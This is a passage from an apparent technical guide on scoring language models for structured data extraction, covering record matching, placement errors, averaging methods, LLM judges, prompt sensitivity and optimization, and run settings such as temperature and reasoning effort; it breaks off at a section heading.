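Scoring a list of records requires matching each extracted record to a reference record. The simplest way is to match them by position, but this fails badly after an omission. Suppose a document reports ten hires, each with an employee and an employer, and the model leaves out the first and gets the other nine right. Every remaining record is now one place too early, so all 20 values count as wrong, although the model found 18 of them.

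A better method compares every extracted record with every reference record and then pairs them one to one. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) does this greedily, accepting the most similar pair first, then the most similar pair among the records that remain. This can produce poor pairings. Suppose the similarities are as follows:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
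|---|---|---|
| Extracted A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Extracted B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy method pairs A with reference 1, which leaves B with reference 2, for a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A with reference 2 and B with reference 1 gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and *LitXBench* uses it to match the materials and measurements in scientific papers.

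The program also needs a minimum similarity for pairing records. The meta-analysis study sets none, so a record the model invented can be paired with one it missed, and their fields then count as wrong values. If a pair had to match on, say, at least half the fields, the same answer would give one false positive and one false negative.

Ferguson and colleagues instead give both lists to a language model, which returns the matched pairs, the missed items and the extra ones. The model can match records that describe the same thing in different words, but its pairings may change from run to run. When the records have a reliable key, such as an invoice number or an employee's name, pairing on the key is simpler and easier to audit.

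Order matters only for some lists, so the evaluator can mark each list in the schema as ordered or unordered. *LitXBench* checks order for the steps of a manufacturing process, where heating then cooling differs from cooling then heating, and ignores it elsewhere.

### Right values in the wrong place

A model can copy every value correctly and still attach some of them to the wrong record or field. Suppose its form for Ana Ruiz swaps her two employers, listing Rapid Wien as the new one and the University of Michigan as the former one. The form contains every value from the reference, but only three of the five fields are correct. A check that looks for each value anywhere in the answer would miss the error.

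Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, measured placement errors separately from reading errors. They gave six open models 48 short records, such as students with their school and class, and asked for the same data as nested JSON. The task required no inference, and a simple program could do it perfectly. On one of the three nesting structures, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Qwen3.5-27B kept 99.7% and put 99.6% in the right place.

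In most errors, the model put a whole record in the wrong place. Among the misplaced values that the researchers could trace to a unique destination, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record. For example, a student's name and grade stayed together but ended up under the wrong class. These errors are hard to spot by reading because each record looks fine on its own.

The experiment tested only open models, and the larger ones did much better than the small ones, so its results don't show how often a flagship model would misplace records. An evaluator can easily repeat the measurement, though, by computing the share of reference values that appear anywhere in the answer and the share that appear in the right place. A large gap between the two suggests misplacement, while two equally low figures mean the model missed or misread the information. The comparison should exclude frequent values,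 such as "yes" or 0, because they will nearly always appear somewhere in the answer.

### Valid, correct and perfect records

Singh and colleagues used seven measures in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (SOB). The model gets a text, a question and a schema, and has to return a JSON record. The table gives GPT-5.4's average over text passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The figure for perfect records leaves out the transcripts.

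| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | answers that parse and fit the schema | 0.993 |
| Type safety | values of the right data type | 0.993 |
| Path recall | reference fields present in the answer | 0.988 |
| Structure coverage | F1 over the fields present | 0.981 |
| Faithfulness | overlap in words with the reference values | 0.869 |
| Value accuracy | values identical to the reference | 0.798 |
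| Perfect response | records identical to the reference | 0.469 |

99% of the answers were valid, 80% of the values were correct and 47% of the records were perfect. A company that checked only validity would miss that more than half the records differed from the reference in at least one value. The share of perfect records also depends on how many values each record contains. If 80% of values are correct and errors fall at random, a record with three values has a 51% chance of being perfect (0.8³), while one with ten values has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

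The 80% probably understates how many values were right. SOB requires identical text, so it marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American". One of its sample schemas includes a free-text field for the model's reasoning, which is very unlikely to match the reference word for word. SOB also compares lists by position. Singh and colleagues defend this for receipts and timelines, but acknowledge that it over-penalizes lists whose order has no meaning. The faithfulness score gives partial credit for matching words, so "American film director" scores 0.5 against "American".

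SOB's overall score is the plain average of its seven measures, four of which concern structure, where nearly every model does well. GPT-5.4 ranks first overall with 0.870, but third on value accuracy, behind the open models GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B, and sixth on perfect records. Value accuracy is the more useful ranking for someone who wants correct data.

### How averaging changes the result

Common types dominate micro-F1, because it pools the counts of all types. Macro-averaging computes a score for each group, such as each entity type, and takes the mean, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test set has 500 persons and 50 miscellaneous names. The model finds 450 of the persons, with 50 false positives, and 15 of the miscellaneous names, with 35 false positives. F1 is 0.90 on persons and 0.30 on miscellaneous names. Macro-F1 is 0.60, while micro-F1 is much higher:

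F1 = 2 × 465 / (2 × 465 + 85 + 85) = 930/1,100 = 0.85

Han and colleagues measured a similar gap between types for GPT-4 on CoNLL-2003. Its F1 was 0.84 on the two most common types and 0.55 on the two rarer ones, while the micro-F1 over all four was 0.72. Macro-F1 reveals a weak type, but chance errors on a type with only ten test items can change it a lot. Reporting F1 and the number of reference items for every type avoids having to choose between micro-F1 and macro-F1.

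Averaging matters even more when documents differ in size. In Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark, 84% of the field checks belong to the financial reports, for which no model returned a valid answer. Depending on the averaging, the same results give these pass rates:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Every field counts equally | 4.6% |
| Every field counts equally, financial reports left out | 28.0% |
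| Every document counts equally | 25.1% |
| Every document type counts equally | 21.6% |

The score for each document type is more informative than any of the four averages: 56% on credit agreements, 21% on research papers, 18% on résumés, 12.5% on sports results and 0% on financial reports. The 4.6% makes it look as if the models can hardly extract anything, and the 28.0% doesn't show the complete failure on financial reports. The six models happen to rank in the same order whether fields or document types count equally.

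In SOB, the way sources are weighted changes the ranking. Its overall figures weight each source by the number and difficulty of its records, so text passages make up 93% of the total. GPT-5.4's value accuracy of 0.80 combines 0.83 on text, 0.55 on scanned documents and 0.18 on meeting transcripts. If the three sources counted equally, it would be 0.52. Gemma 4 31B, tenth in the published ranking by value accuracy, would then come first because it did best on scanned documents. For a company that processes only scanned documents, the scores on that source are more useful than either average.

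The weights in the average score should match the planned use. If a company receives nine invoices for every contract, the average should reflect that ratio. If every wrong field takes a clerk the same time to correct, each field should count equally.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Exact rules work worst on event arguments, because annotators and models can describe the same participant in many ways. "Metastasized" and "cancer has spread" share no words. Sharif, Gatto and colleagues (2025), in *REGen*, compare each predicted argument with the reference in three stages:

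1. Identical strings match.
2. A program compares the embeddings of the remaining pairs and accepts those with a similarity above 0.85. The researchers chose this threshold by checking 500 pairs by hand. At 0.75, 8.3% of the pairs were misjudged, and at 0.85 only 1.8%.
3. GPT-4o judges whether the pairs still unmatched mean the same thing in the context of the document.

The table gives GPT-4o's zero-shot F1 as an extractor after each stage, and after a correction for wrongly accepted matches.

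| Dataset | Identical | + Embeddings | + Judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online health discussions (DiscourseEE) | 0.168 | 0.231 | 0.499 | 0.462 |
| Reports of drug side effects (PHEE) | 0.537 | 0.619 | 0.790 | 0.777 |
| News (RAMS) | 0.194 | 0.232 | 0.374 | 0.362 |
| Mixed sources (GENEVA) | 0.192 | 0.334 | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| Long news stories (DocEE) | 0.219 | 0.317 | 0.564 | 0.521 |
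| Wikipedia (WikiEvents) | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

For the correction, human annotators checked 150 matches from each stage on each dataset, and Sharif and colleagues reduced each stage's contribution by its share of wrong matches. On the health discussions, the shares were 0% for identical strings, 2.7% for embeddings and 13.3% for the judge. The embeddings had added 0.063 to F1 and the judge 0.268, so the corrected score is roughly

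0.168 + 0.973 × 0.063 + 0.867 × 0.268 = 0.46

Half of this score comes from the judge, the least reliable stage. The annotators disagreed with 111 matches. In 57 of them the judge accepted the wrong person, usually when the reference was a pronoun such as "he" and the model had given a name. Another 15 involved numbers, such as "14 mg" accepted for "6 mg", and 10 involved dates. An evaluator can prevent the number and date errors by comparing those values with a program instead of a judge.

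Sharif and colleagues report 87.67% agreement between their judge and humans, but the only errors they counted were wrongly accepted matches. They left out correct answers that the judge rejected so that the corrected score would be a lower bound. One reference argument can also match several predictions, so a model that lists the same treatment in three wordings gets three correct predictions, which inflates precision.

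Fane, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *BEMEAE*, found much weaker agreement for the same model, GPT-4o, as a judge. On 500 arguments from the news data that simpler rules had marked as wrong, its verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.84 between two humans. Both results can be true, because the kappa, unlike the 87.67%, corrects for chance and counts errors in both directions, and it was measured only on cases the simpler rules had not accepted. The kappa is the better guide to how far a judge can replace a human annotator.

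### Whether the judge changes the ranking

Fane and colleagues scored nine trained systems on two datasets and found that exact match was a poor way to rank them. On the news data, BART-Gen, which writes its answers as free text, rose from seventh to second when humans judged the doubtful cases, and its F1 rose from 0.460 to 0.610. TagPrime-C fell from third to sixth.

Much of the change came from fixed rules that need no judge. The rules ignore articles and punctuation, accept the same name elsewhere in the text, allow descriptive words around a one-word reference, and treat "weapons and explosives" as equal to the two items listed separately. On the GENEVA data, the rule about lists raised the scores of three of the systems that generate text by more than 0.06 and left the other six unchanged. Prompted models also write their answers as text, so exact match could penalize them in the same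 way.

The GPT-4o judge then put 35 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human judges on both datasets, but it understated the F1 of every system. Fane and colleagues conclude that an automatic judge is reliable for ranking systems but not for estimating F1. On GENEVA, the judge added little because the fixed rules alone had already ordered 34 of the 36 pairs correctly. For most comparisons, an evaluator can start with fixed rules and add a judge only if many of the remaining mismatches turn out to be correct answers.

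### Checking a judge before using it

The following procedure needs a few hundred labelled pairs.

1. Apply the fixed rules first, so that the judge sees only the pairs they leave unmatched.
2. Draw a random sample of those pairs from development documents, with answers from every model under test. Sharif and colleagues used 150 pairs per dataset.
3. Have two people label each pair as a match or not, using the annotation guidelines and the source document. They should not know which model wrote the answer.
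4. Test several judge models and prompts on the sample. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 86% of Sharif and colleagues' pairs when it answered directly and on 78% when it reasoned step by step first, while GPT-3.5 did better with reasoning. In Fane and colleagues' test, detailed instructions and the reference argument gave the best agreement.
5. Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.
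6. Fix the judge's version and prompt before scoring the test set, and publish the exact-match score next to the judged one.

With the counts from step 5, you can correct for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Suppose the judge accepts 120 of 200 doubtful pairs, and in the sample 10% of its acceptances and 15% of its rejections are wrong. The estimated number of true matches is 120 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.15 = 120. Correcting only the acceptances would give 108.

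The choice of human annotators also affects how well a judge appears to agree with humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, although the scores within each group were reliable. Judging a summary is much more subjective than deciding whether two strings name the same employer, so the gap should be smaller for extraction. Still, people who know the annotation guidelines should label the sample, and the report should state who they were.

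The judge's prompt should not hint at the right verdict. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), LLM judges scored whether two database entries described the same thing, and some prompts revealed the correct label. With those prompts, the judges' scores for truly matching pairs correlated only weakly with human scores (0.23 to 0.41). These low correlations may exaggerate the problem, because humans gave nearly all of these pairs very high scores, which left little variation to correlate.

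The judge, like a model that checks reference labels, should not be one of the models being compared, and preferably should not come from the same developer as any of them. Ferguson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in a comparison that Gemini 3 Flash won. That does not prove the judge was biased, but adding a second judge from another company would have been an inexpensive way to check.

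### Sorting the errors

A score doesn't show what to fix. Han and colleagues sorted GPT-4's zero-shot errors into seven types, which make a good template for error analysis. The table lists these types, with an added example of each from the sentence about Ana Ruiz.

| Error type | Example | Entities (CoNLL-2003) | Relation triplets (CoNLL-2004) | Event triggers (ACE 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
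| Missing span | Rapid Wien is not in the answer | 443 | 294 | 215 |
| Missing type | Rapid Wien is there, but not as an organization | 546 | 27 | 24 |
| Unmentioned span | "Austria", which is not in the sentence | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| Unannotated span | Friday | 227 | 188 | 178 |
| Incorrect span offsets | The University of Michigan | 204 | 0 | 23 |
| Undefined type | Rapid Wien as a football club | 44 | 2 | 0 |
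| Incorrect type | Rapid Wien as a location | 481 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,948 | 554 | 460 |

Missing spans and missing types are false negatives, and the other five error categories are false positives. A wrongly typed name such as Rapid Wien is therefore counted twice, as an incorrect type and as a missing type. On CoNLL-2003, the three rows about types add up to 1,071 errors, or 55% of the total, but they come from only about 550 wrongly labelled names.

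GPT-4's main problem with entities was choosing the type, which better label definitions can address. Triplets and triggers need other remedies, because missing and unannotated spans made up 87% of the errors on triplets and 85% on triggers. Han and colleagues suspect that the annotators should have labeled many of the unannotated spans. The error counts come from a 2024 version of GPT-4, so a newer model may make quite different errors.

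*Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) avoids double counting by pairing each predicted span with an overlapping reference span and giving each pair one label: correct, wrong boundary, wrong type, or wrong boundary and type. Unpaired predicted spans are labeled spurious, and unpaired reference spans are labeled missed. Under this scheme, the four records at the start of this section contain three errors instead of five: a wrong boundary for the university, a wrong type for Rapid Wien and a spurious Friday. Each error corresponds to one possible change in the prompt. The evaluator should classify errors this way on development answers.

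## Testing how much the score depends on the prompt

Two early evaluations of ChatGPT on CoNLL-2003, both without demonstrations, produced quite different scores. Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.672, and Han and colleagues measured 0.601. Their prompts differed, but so did several other things:

- Han and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues name only "ChatGPT".
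- Li and colleagues tested all 3,453 sentences of the test set. Han and colleagues removed duplicates and used at most 3,000.
- Han and colleagues asked for a list of type and name pairs, without explanation. The one full prompt that Li and colleagues print, for event detection, asks for nine fields per event, including a reason and a confidence score. Their entity prompt may have been similar.
- Han and colleagues used strict match. Li and colleagues say only that their metrics follow earlier work.

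It is unclear how much of the 0.071 gap comes from the prompt, but it could be all of it. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 four versions of their entity prompt and used the same scoring rule, F1 ranged from 0.673 to 0.744, also a spread of 0.071. But on event triggers in the ACE 2005 data, the two studies got 0.171 and 0.176 for ChatGPT, despite using different prompts and subsets of the data.

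### Evidence that the prompt matters

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models are sensitive to changes in prompt formatting that don't affect the meaning. The following year, Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions of existing benchmarks and found that both the scores and the ranking of models depended on the wording. They recommended evaluating models with several prompts.

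Changing the prompt can change a model's rank substantially. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on programming tasks with three prompts per task, and Claude 3.5 Haiku placed anywhere from third to eighteenth depending on the prompt. The change in score behind this may be small. The paper shows the effect for two tasks, and on one of them, code review, only 1.3 points separate third place from eighteenth in the overall results.

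The closest evidence for extraction comes from hospital discharge summaries. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested three prompts for one schema. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages first, and one asked a separate question for each field. Murin ran all three on two sizes of GPT-5.4 and compared the answers with each other, since there were no reference labels. The main reason for admission, chosen from 47 tags, changed on about one note in eight when the prompt changed and on close to half when the model changed.

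This result is reassuring for anyone comparing two models, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy, and all three prompts can produce the same wrong tag. Murin had also used a model to rewrite the questionnaire prompt where its tags kept differing from those of the other two, which probably raised the agreement. Prompts written by three different people might agree less.

Some models are much more sensitive to the prompt than others. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) compared two prompts for extracting measurements from heart examination reports. The prompts differed only in the structure of the JSON template. GPT-OSS's results hardly changed, while a Mistral model's changed a lot.

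In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) counted how many individual answers change when someone rewords the prompt. They tested three models on three classification tasks with medical records, such as finding the documented subtype of multiple sclerosis. Even after they tuned each prompt for accuracy, paraphrasing it changed 7% to 45% of the answers, depending on the model and task. Each run used only 50 records, and they did not test entity extraction.

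Part of this variation could be randomness, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, separated randomness from the effect of wording by asking each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two runs of the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on one set of factual questions, two wordings disagreed 17.2% of the time and two runs 6.6%. The size of the effect may not carry over to extraction, because they varied the question and kept the task instructions fixed, whereas an extraction test varies the instructions and keeps the document fixed.

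Some prompts clearly work better than others, but it is hard to establish which one is best. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for three small open models on school mathematics and general knowledge questions, repeating the ranking on five random draws of 200 questions. Bad prompts reliably ranked near the bottom, but the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five draws. In one case, a different prompt ranked first in each draw.

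### The case that rigid scoring causes the variation

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. A model may give the right answer under every prompt but phrase it differently, and a rigid program marks some phrasings wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and with a language model as judge.

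For each benchmark, they ranked the models under every template and used Spearman's correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) to measure how well the rankings agreed. The table compares the two scoring methods on the same models. The last column is based on human annotators' judgments of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual rules | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 prompts |
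|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the usual rules and 0.005 with the judge. The usual rules for MATH already simplify expressions and check whether two answers are equivalent, and there they were as stable as the judge.

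The argument is strong for multiple-choice questions, but it has two limits. First, the usual rules on the three science benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer option. Evaluators of closed models usually can't obtain these probabilities, so they would not have had that problem. Second, wording still mattered for individual questions, as the last column shows. On GPQA Diamond, humans found that at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct on nearly half the questions. Average accuracy can stay level because some answers get better while others get worse.

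### Which explanation fits extraction

None of the six benchmarks involves extraction, where the exact form of the answer is partly what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, one prompt may lead a model to return "The University of Michigan" and another "University of Michigan", which strict match scores differently. This difference is an artifact of scoring if a person will read the records, but a real failure if a program will look the string up in a database. Any scoring rule should, however, count the change when a reworded prompt leads the model to label Rapid Wien a location instead of an organization.

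An evaluator can check whether the prompts changed span boundaries or the extracted items and labels by rescoring the saved answers with a looser matching rule. Suppose strict F1 ranges from 0.62 to 0.74 across six prompts. If ignoring articles and punctuation narrows the range to 0.75 to 0.77, the prompts mostly changed span boundaries. If the range stays as wide, they changed which items the model found or how it labelled them.

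Sensitivity to the prompt can also point to an unclear label definition. Murin's schema had 17 yes-or-no fields with a third value, "not documented", for findings the note doesn't mention. Agreement between prompts on these fields was moderate, with a median kappa of 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so it was mainly about whether the note denied a finding or left it out, not whether the finding was present. Since a more capable model did not help, a better definition or a simpler schema is more promising.

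A fair test of sensitivity to wording also has to keep the information in the prompts the same. The four prompts that Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 contained different advice. When one prompt includes the annotators' rule about football clubs and another omits it, the difference in F1 measures the value of the rule and is little evidence of how sensitive the model is to wording.

### Running several prompts

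A multi-prompt test for extraction can follow these steps:

1. Write down the fixed content: the label definitions, the rules on span boundaries, the demonstrations and the schema. Every prompt must contain all of it.
2. Write five to ten prompts that express this content differently. Vary the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels and the layout, such as definitions in a list or in prose, and the document before or after the instructions. With four labels, rotating the list so that each label comes first once takes only four prompts.
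3. Keep the required output the same. Murin's quote-first prompt made the model write out evidence before answering, which can improve the answers for reasons unrelated to wording.
4. Check the paraphrases by hand if a language model wrote them. Gao and colleagues did this with paraphrases from GPT-4o. A paraphrase that turns "leave out nationalities" into "focus on companies" has changed the task.
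5. Run every prompt on every model with the same documents. Six prompts, three models and 200 documents make 3,600 requests.
6. Report the F1 for each prompt, then the mean, the range and the worst case for each model.

The number of prompts tested belongs in the report, because the lowest of ten scores is usually lower than the lowest of three. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave much the same results as over 100 on ARC-Challenge, so a dozen is probably enough.

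Another design gives each test item one randomly chosen prompt, so it needs no more model calls than an ordinary run. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which tested models on relation extraction, used ten templates this way to reduce the influence of any single one. This gives a fair average across the prompts, but the evaluator can't tell how any one prompt would have scored on the whole test set.

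The mean also doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same items each time. Suppose two models each find 80 of 100 reference records under each of two prompts. The first finds the same 80 both times. The second finds 65 under both prompts and a different 15 under each, so it finds 95 at least once. Both have the same average recall. A user who runs one prompt and needs predictable results should prefer the first model, while someone who can run two prompts and have a person check the combined list should prefer the second. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Faghih and colleagues found that for about half, the better model depended on whether one success in five wordings was enough or all five had to succeed.

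### Two models under three prompts

Suppose two models get the following F1 scores on the same documents:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Range | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.690 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.697 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

An evaluator who tried only prompt 1 or prompt 2 would report that A is better, and one who tried only prompt 3 would report that B is. A scores 0.04 higher when each model uses its best prompt, and B scores 0.07 higher when each uses its worst. B also has the higher mean, but by less than 0.01, which is too little to mean anything.

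If the company will use one fixed prompt, A with prompt 2 is the better choice, provided it still leads on documents not used to choose the prompt. If several teams will write their own prompts or edit a shared one, B is safer. Before deciding, the evaluator should read A's answers to prompt 3. If many of them are invalid JSON, a small change to the parser might raise the score to the level of the others. If A has confused two labels, the label definitions should be reviewed.

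### Choosing the best prompt on the test set

Reporting only A's 0.74 would also overstate how good A is. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores tends to be one that had good luck. If N prompts are equally good, and the chance errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed the true one by about

inflation = c(N) × σ

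where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.015, this gives:

| Prompts tried | c(N) | Inflation of the best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.038 |

Different prompts' scores on the same documents are correlated, so σ should include only the error that differs between prompts. Even so, picking the best of 20 equally good prompts on the test set can produce a gain that looks publishable.

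*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured the effect on real data. On a dataset of online comments, the best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 0.019 in balanced accuracy for the worst-served group. If none of the prompts had been better than the starting prompt, the best of 36 would have gained 0.027 on average by chance. On another dataset, MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance would produce, so tuning sometimes finds a better prompt.

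Choosing the prompt on the development set and scoring it once on the test set removes this inflation from the reported score, but a small development set can still lead to the wrong choice. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking claims against evidence tied at 16 of 24 development examples, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 new ones. The model got 49 of those 120 wrong under every version of the prompt, so choosing a different version would not have helped with them.

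Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound instead of the highest mean. They score each prompt on K random subsets and subtract a penalty for variation:

lower bound = mean − z × s/√K

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over the subsets, and z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1, the rule did better than picking the highest mean in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. That is a weak result, and the simplest alternative, keeping the shortest prompt when several score about the same, is often as good.

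### Automatic prompt optimization

Software can tune the prompt. Most optimizers repeat a loop much like the one Kim and colleagues used to refine annotation guidelines. A second model, the critic, receives the errors and writes a new prompt, which the optimizer keeps if it scores higher on a validation set. In an extraction test, the validation set would be part of the development set.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that anyone choosing a model for an application should tune the prompt for each model, because companies do this anyway. Using GPT-4o as the critic, they tested five models from 2024 on eight datasets, including an extraction task that turns delivery notes into JSON.

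They used Kendall's tau to compare the model rankings before and after prompt tuning. Tau is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. It averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. For the delivery notes it was 0.40, so seven of the ten pairs kept their order and three switched. In one example, the tuned prompt stopped a model from returning null for values it should have extracted.

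*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found similar reversals: comparing models under their best-performing prompts changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Sadjoli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat their optimization runs, so some of the switches may be luck, especially between models that were close to begin with. Tuning also lowered some scores.

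A small validation set can be enough if the improvement is large. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned prompts for an agent that writes research reports, using 24 validation tasks and a limit of 240 trial runs. The best version appeared by run 156, and two later, longer versions did worse. On 500 test tasks that shared no topic with the tuning tasks, the tuned prompt beat the original by 0.079, with a narrow confidence interval. The large test set made the result convincing, because a gain on 24 tasks alone would have been hard to believe, as the tied prompts in the claim-checking study show.

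To find prompts that are also stable, Kolbeinsson and colleagues scored each candidate on a weighted sum of its accuracy and its resistance to paraphrasing. The table compares the resulting prompts with those tuned for accuracy alone. Values are percentages, and "Changed" is the share of answers that changed under paraphrasing.

| Task | Model | Accuracy only: accuracy | Accuracy only: changed | Both goals: accuracy | Both goals: changed |
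|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chart support the request? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 7.8 | 78.7 | 4.7 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3 | 30.9 | 52.7 | 3.6 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 | 24.9 | 64.7 | 24.2 |
| Is the given answer correct? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 | 8.9 | 65.3 | 1.8 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7 | 22.9 | 57.3 | 16.9 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 26.2 |
| Multiple sclerosis subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 7.3 | 84.0 | 8.2 |
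| | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 22.0 | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 | 17.1 | 88.0 | 15.6 |

Stability improved in eight of nine cases, but accuracy fell in seven. The biggest gain in stability, for Llama 4 Maverick on the first task, came with an accuracy of 52.7% on a yes-or-no question. The model may have started giving the same answer to nearly everything, which is stable but useless. An extraction prompt could fail the same way by making the model return only the most obvious names, so recall needs watching when stability is a goal.

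### An equal tuning budget for every model

Unequal prompt tuning biases a comparison even when the test set stays untouched. Someone who tries 30 prompts on a favoured model and one on its rival will probably find a real improvement for the favourite, but the rival might have improved just as much. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how large this bias can be with embedding models. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their worst or default prompts could put any model in the study first, including the one that normally came last. Published comparisons are rarely that extreme, but reusing a prompt developed on one model for all the others introduces a milder form of the same bias.

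Comparing models after equal prompt tuning requires a definition of "equal". Equal spending gives cheaper models more trials. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much per call as GPT-5.6 Luna, so the same money would buy it roughly ten times as many trials. Flash Lite started below Luna but overtook it after tuning. The best optimizer also differed from model to model, so using a single optimizer can favour some models even if every model gets the same number of trials.

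Counting trials is the simplest rule for an extraction test. A reasonable budget looks like this:

- Every model starts from the same set of prompts and gets the same number of further candidates, for example 20, including those the evaluator discards.
- Every candidate runs on the same development documents. With 50 documents, 20 candidates take 1,000 requests per model.
- If the evaluator uses two optimizers, each model gets both, with half of the candidates from each.
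- The critic, like a judge, is not one of the models under test.
- The evaluator fixes the stopping rule in advance, and does not continue because a favourite is behind.

After tuning, each model runs on the test set with the common starting prompts and with its own tuned prompt. The results under the common prompts show how the models compare for someone who writes an ordinary prompt, and the tuned results show what each model can reach with this much tuning. The report should also give the tuned prompt's development score. If the tuned prompt scored 0.81 on the development set and 0.75 on the test set, while the starting prompt scored 0.72 on both, half or more of the apparent gain came from fitting the prompt to the development documents.

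## Model settings, repeated runs and error bars

The score depends on how the evaluator runs the model as well as on the prompt. Two groups can send the same prompt to the same model and get different scores because one left the reasoning effort at its default or set a lower token limit. Even a group that repeats its own run exactly may get a slightly different score.

### Settings to fix and report

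- **Model version and platform.** The record needs the full model ID, the dates of the run and the platform. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own interface does not apply.
- **Temperature,** if the model still accepts it.
- **Reasoning effort,** set explicitly even if the default would do.
- **Output token limit.** For reasoning models this covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.
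- **System prompt,** in full, or a note that there was none.
- **Structured output mode,** on or off, with the schema as the provider received it.
- **Fallback.** Anthropic offers an option that re-runs refused requests on another model. With it on, the score may mix two models.

Evaluators used to set temperature to 0 routinely, but many current models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error for any non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting without returning an error, so an evaluator may report a temperature of 0 that had no effect.

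Where temperature still works, a low value mainly makes answers more consistent. *LLM4Trust* (2026) repeated each test five times per setting and found that lower temperatures gave more consistent answers but had no clear relation to accuracy. Very high values do harm. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), answers at a temperature of 2.0 often strayed so far from the expected format that the researchers could not score them.

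Reasoning effort now matters more, and its defaults differ between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash defaults to medium and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to minimal. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. An evaluator who compares the two Claude models at their defaults is therefore comparing high effort with medium. Setting both to medium doesn't make them equal either, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more at the same level. The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI returns with each answer, is a better basis for comparison than the effort level.

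### What one benchmark's settings could hide

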